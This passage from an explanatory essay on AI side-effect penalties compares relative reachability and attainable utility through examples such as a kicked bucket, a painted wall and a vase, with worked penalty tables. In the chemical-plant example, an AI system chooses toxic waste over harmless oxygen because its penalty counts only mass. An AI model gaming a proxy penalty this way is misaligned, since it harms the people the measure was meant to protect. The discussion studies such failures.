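Donald Hobson, another commenter, tried to choose the description without using human preferences, by favouring facts that help to predict what happens next. For a shaken box of sand, the average speed of the sand is a good fact, and so is the position of each grain. A scrambled code computed from the position of one atom is a bad one, because knowing it hardly helps to predict the state of the box a moment later.

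The robot would get an hour to act and another hour to reverse its action. The action would count as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the good descriptions close to what they would have been had it done nothing. If the bucket's water would only have ended up in the pool, the robot can kick the bucket, because knowing about slightly different eddies in a pool doesn't help predict anything important. The robot has to leave the bucket alone if the water is meant for a nuclear reactor that will explode when the water contains the wrong salts, because many good descriptions of the future would include whether the reactor works and how much radiation is in the air.

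Armstrong answered that this resembles entropy, because the robot has to return to a macrostate, a group of detailed states that count as the same. But what people count as the same varies too much for that to work. Purple-tinted alcohol can replace the water if someone needs a liquid of any kind, but nothing can replace it if it is from the husband's last bath.

Armstrong also asked whether human judgement determined which effects counted as significant. Hobson said it did not, and that the amount of energy involved could be the criterion instead. A robot could then shuffle a pack of cards that was already well shuffled, even if the new order went on to have a huge effect. It could also ignore its chaotic influence on the weather, which is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But if it worked out how to cause a hurricane with a particular twitch of its elbow, the rule would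 forbid the twitch.

This method works well for the reactor but badly for the bath water. If the robot refills the bucket from the pool and nobody notices, hardly anything predictable changes and very little energy is involved. Hobson offered the method only as a rough sketch, and said it would be no surprise if every version failed.

Lindner and colleagues give an example in which a smaller physical quantity does more harm than a larger one. An AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It can choose between reactions, some of which produce toxic waste and others only harmless waste such as oxygen. The penalty gives it a reason to prefer a small mass of poison to a large mass of oxygen. Increasing the penalty doesn't fix this, and a large enough penalty shuts the plant down.

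### The rotated shell and the yellow wall

Alexander Turner, who developed the attainable utility penalty, thought that comparing states of the world was the wrong starting point. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argued that people slip from asking why an event feels like a big deal to asking the easier question of how different two states are. Losing your keys or failing a critical exam can be a big deal while hardly changing any objects.

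In an exchange with Krakovna and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, earlier that year, Turner had used two examples against relative reachability. In one, a person must choose between two actions:

- rotating a huge shell of the observable universe by 180 degrees, although nobody will ever be able to reach it;
- ruining the planet, apart from what the person needs to survive.

Every state reachable after the rotation has the shell in its new position, while every state reachable from the baseline has it in the old one. The two sets don't overlap, so RR is as high as it can be from that baseline, just as it was with the permanent log. Ruining the planet leaves some overlap, because a ruined planet was also reachable from the baseline. RR is therefore higher for the rotation than for ruining the planet, although the rotation makes no difference to anyone.

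Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on a similar example about stars in TurnTrout's post, replied that the change is huge only in a complete description of the universe. A useful agent has a much smaller model of the world, and would leave out distant stars for the same reason that it leaves out the air molecules it pushes aside. This is plausible for the shell, but an agent that leaves out whatever doesn't affect its task may also leave out the vase beside its path.

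In Turner's other, more ordinary example, one action paints part of a wall yellow and the other ravages the surroundings. The agent can only paint the wall now, and it knows no way to remove the paint before discounting makes the repair worthless. It can still ravage the surroundings later. Turner argued that RR again gives the higher penalty to the harmless action, painting. Meneghin's reply works less well here because a robot indoors has good reason to keep track of walls.

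A small model shows when this is true. Suppose the room contains ten things that the agent can break but not mend, and a wall that is either plain or yellow. This gives 2 × 2^10, or 2,048, states. Without discounting, the RR penalties are:

| How the penalty is computed | Painting the wall | Breaking all ten things |
|---|---|---|
| Whole states, painting possible only now | 0.5000 | 0.4995 |
| Whole states, painting also possible later | 0.5000 | 0.9990 |
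| Whole states with similarity, painting possible only now | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| One feature at a time, painting possible only now | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| The same, with the wall recorded as 100 tiles | 0.45 | 0.045 |

In the first row, painting loses all 1,024 states with a plain wall. Breaking everything loses 1,023 of them, because the state with a plain wall and ten broken things is still reachable. So Turner is right, but the difference is only one state.

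The result depends on the paint being available only now. If the agent could also paint the wall later, the baseline would include the yellow states, and breaking everything would lose all but two of the 2,048 states. The penalty for breaking everything would be twice the penalty for painting. But with a different count of whole and broken states, painting could still get the larger penalty, as the k/(k + m) formula for a single vase implies.

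Even when the paint is available only now, relative reachability gives the right ranking once it includes a measure of similarity. The third row uses the similarity formula with a distance of 0.1 for the wall's colour and 1 for each broken thing. But whoever chooses those distances has already judged that paint matters less than breakage. This fits Turner's complaint that scaling up relative reachability would require a sensible representation of the world state and "a perfect distance metric".

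Turner listed the steps a real robot would have to take. It would guess the state of the world from its observations, predict the state that would hold if it did nothing, and work out which states it could reach from each. It would also have to decide how much each difference between states matters and which states to care about. Turner argued that the attainable utility penalty needs only an ordinary model for predicting observations.

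Shah thought the two methods differed less than Turner suggested. After further discussion with Turner, Shah accepted that attainable utility would penalize painting a wall much less than relative reachability would, since a reward function usually depends on only a few aspects of the state. But relative reachability can get the same benefit if it uses features of the state instead of whole states.

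The fourth row of the table applies this idea to 11 features with two possible values each, which makes 22 targets such as "the wall is plain" or "the lamp is whole". Painting the wall makes one of these targets unreachable, and breaking everything makes ten unreachable. The colour of the wall no longer affects whether the agent can reach "the lamp is whole", whereas when the targets were complete states, painting the wall made every state with a plain wall unreachable.

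Someone still has to choose the features, and the number chosen affects the penalties just as the number of states did. If the model records the colour of each of 100 tiles on the painted part of the wall, the two penalties swap exactly. If the designer records only the ten breakable things, painting gets no penalty, which is acceptable unless the paint covers something valuable, such as a mural.

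### When two descriptions should give the same penalty

In the same exchange, Krakovna worked out what it would mean for a penalty not to depend on the description. The analysis begins with a chain in which each item is a function of the one before:

1. The microstate is the complete physical configuration, down to the quarks.
2. The observation is what the agent perceives, such as the pixels of a camera image.
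3. The macrostate is a group of observations that the agent treats as the same. Any rule for forming such groups is a coarse-graining.
4. The features are a coarse-graining that splits into separate aspects, such as whether the vase is whole and what colour it is.

The penalty is computed over macrostates. Information lost earlier in the chain can't be recovered later, so if the robot's camera can't detect salt, no way of grouping its images will protect the salt balance. Krakovna noted elsewhere in the discussion that limited perception has an advantage, because a robot that can't see air molecules won't treat their positions as important. But it may also miss a poisonous gas.

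Krakovna's definition uses the true reward, the reward function that captures what people actually want. A description is consistent with the true reward if microstates with different true rewards always have different descriptions. A penalty is representation-invariant if it has the same value under every consistent description.

The definition must be restricted to consistent descriptions. Otherwise it would cover a description that puts the whole world into a single macrostate, where the penalty is always 0, and an invariant penalty would then have to be 0 under every description.

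Krakovna claimed that relative reachability (RR) over single macrostates is not invariant, because the contents of each macrostate depend on the coarse-graining. RR can be invariant if its targets are sets of macrostates and the designer defines them using the coarsest description consistent with the true reward. The agent reaches a set by reaching any state in it.

Krakovna's example was a room with a vase that may be blue or green. Suppose the owner wants a vase but doesn't care about its colour. The vase is green, and the robot can either smash it or paint it blue, and can undo neither. Without discounting, RR is:

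| Targets | Smashing the vase | Painting it blue |
|---|---|---|
| Vase; no vase | 1/2 | 0 |
| Green vase; blue vase; no vase | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Green or blue vase; no vase | 1/2 | 0 |
| Every possible set of the three finer states | 3/7 | 1/7 |

The first two rows use single macrostates from two descriptions, both consistent with what the owner wants. The penalties for both actions differ between these rows, which confirms that this version of RR is not invariant. The third row keeps the finer description but treats "green or blue vase" as one target, and its penalties match those in the first row.

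The last row shows that using sets isn't enough by itself. One of the seven possible sets contains only the green vase, so painting it blue still incurs a penalty. The designer has to know that green and blue should count as the same before choosing the sets.

Sets also allow one model to cover all three versions of the bucket. Let the bucket be full of the original water, full of other water with the right salts, full of pool water, or empty. After the kick, the discounted loss is:

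- 0.02 for the target "any full bucket";
- 0.87 for the target "the original water or any water with the right salts";
- 1 for the target "the original water".

These are the three UR values from the first table. Weights on single states don't reproduce them as naturally. In this four-state model, only the state with the original water becomes harder to reach after the kick, so its weight has to reflect everything the owner might care about. A factory owner would be just as happy with newly mixed water. R is supposed to measure how hard repairs are, but to get a penalty of 0.87, the designer would have to lower the weight of the original water to reflect how long remixing takes, and change it again if someone installed a mixing machine by the pool.

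Sets of states would also help in a world where no exact state recurs. Krakovna made this point about chaotic environments, where each action leads to a different collection of states. The agent can't preserve any one state, but it can preserve its ability to have a whole vase in the room.

Krakovna's condition for consistency is slightly too weak for computing reachability. An owner may value an empty vase equally whether it is whole or glued, so the coarsest consistent description can merge the two states. Merging them creates the same false path as the coarse camera did. The robot can therefore safely use the coarse description to choose targets, but it needs a finer model to work out whether it can reach them.

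The larger difficulty is that nobody has the true reward. If a different owner prefers green vases, the description with just "vase" and "no vase" is no longer consistent, and the 0 for painting the vase blue is a mistake, even though the vase and the paint are the same. Krakovna applied this to Armstrong's bucket, saying that a penalty with no information about human preferences can't guarantee that its description is one of the consistent ones, so the penalty may be the same for a treasured bucket and a worthless one. Armstrong called this an excellent summary.

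### The same test for attainable utility

Turner's attainable utility penalty passes and fails Krakovna's test in the same cases as relative reachability (RR). A reward for having a vase in the room is the same whether or not the model has separate states for blue and green vases. But a reward function chosen at random over the finer states will probably give the two colours different values, so permanently painting the vase changes how much of that reward the agent can collect. With one reward for each of the three finer states and no discounting, attainable utility gives the same 2/3 and 1/3 as RR. Krakovna concluded that both methods are invariant only if the designer defines them over the coarsest consistent description.

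In the comments on Armstrong's post, Turner disputed that the penalty depends on such a description. Turner argued that in a partially observable world, where the agent sees only part of the state, the rewards apply to what the agent senses, so the designer doesn't have to think about molecules. The robot would walk round the bucket because kicking it would disturb most attainable rewards. For the wall, Turner imagined random rewards that are based on the pixels the agent sees and added up over time. Even if a reward made yellow pixels undesirable, the agent could look at another part of the room and collect nearly as much as before.

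This explains why the wall gets a low penalty, but it doesn't help with the bucket when only the salts matter. If the robot can refill the bucket with pool water that looks the same, rewards based on camera pixels hardly change. Adding a salt sensor would change the result, so the choice of sensors has a similar effect to the choice of states.

Armstrong objected that randomly chosen rewards might or might not include some that depend on the salts or the molecules. Depending on which rewards it has, the agent could protect a bucket that nobody wants or kick one that somebody wants.

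michaelcohen was more hopeful. For most goals, a new bucket with the same salt content is about as good as the old one, so the loss in attainable utility is roughly the cost of making it. An expensive mixture would therefore get more protection than a cheap one, and a mixture with many uses more than one with few, without any information about human preferences. michaelcohen was very unsure that the penalty would work this way in practice. If it did, it would protect the factory's water but not the bath water, which has no use to anyone except the person who kept it.

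In a comment on TurnTrout's post, riceissa asked what attainable utility adds if the AI has to understand human values before it can tell what has a high impact on people. Matthew Barnett replied that an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can may cause a catastrophe, whereas a penalty that uses slightly wrong rewards may still protect most of what people want. He cited a finding from Turner's research that the penalty tends to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when that reward is not among those in the penalty.
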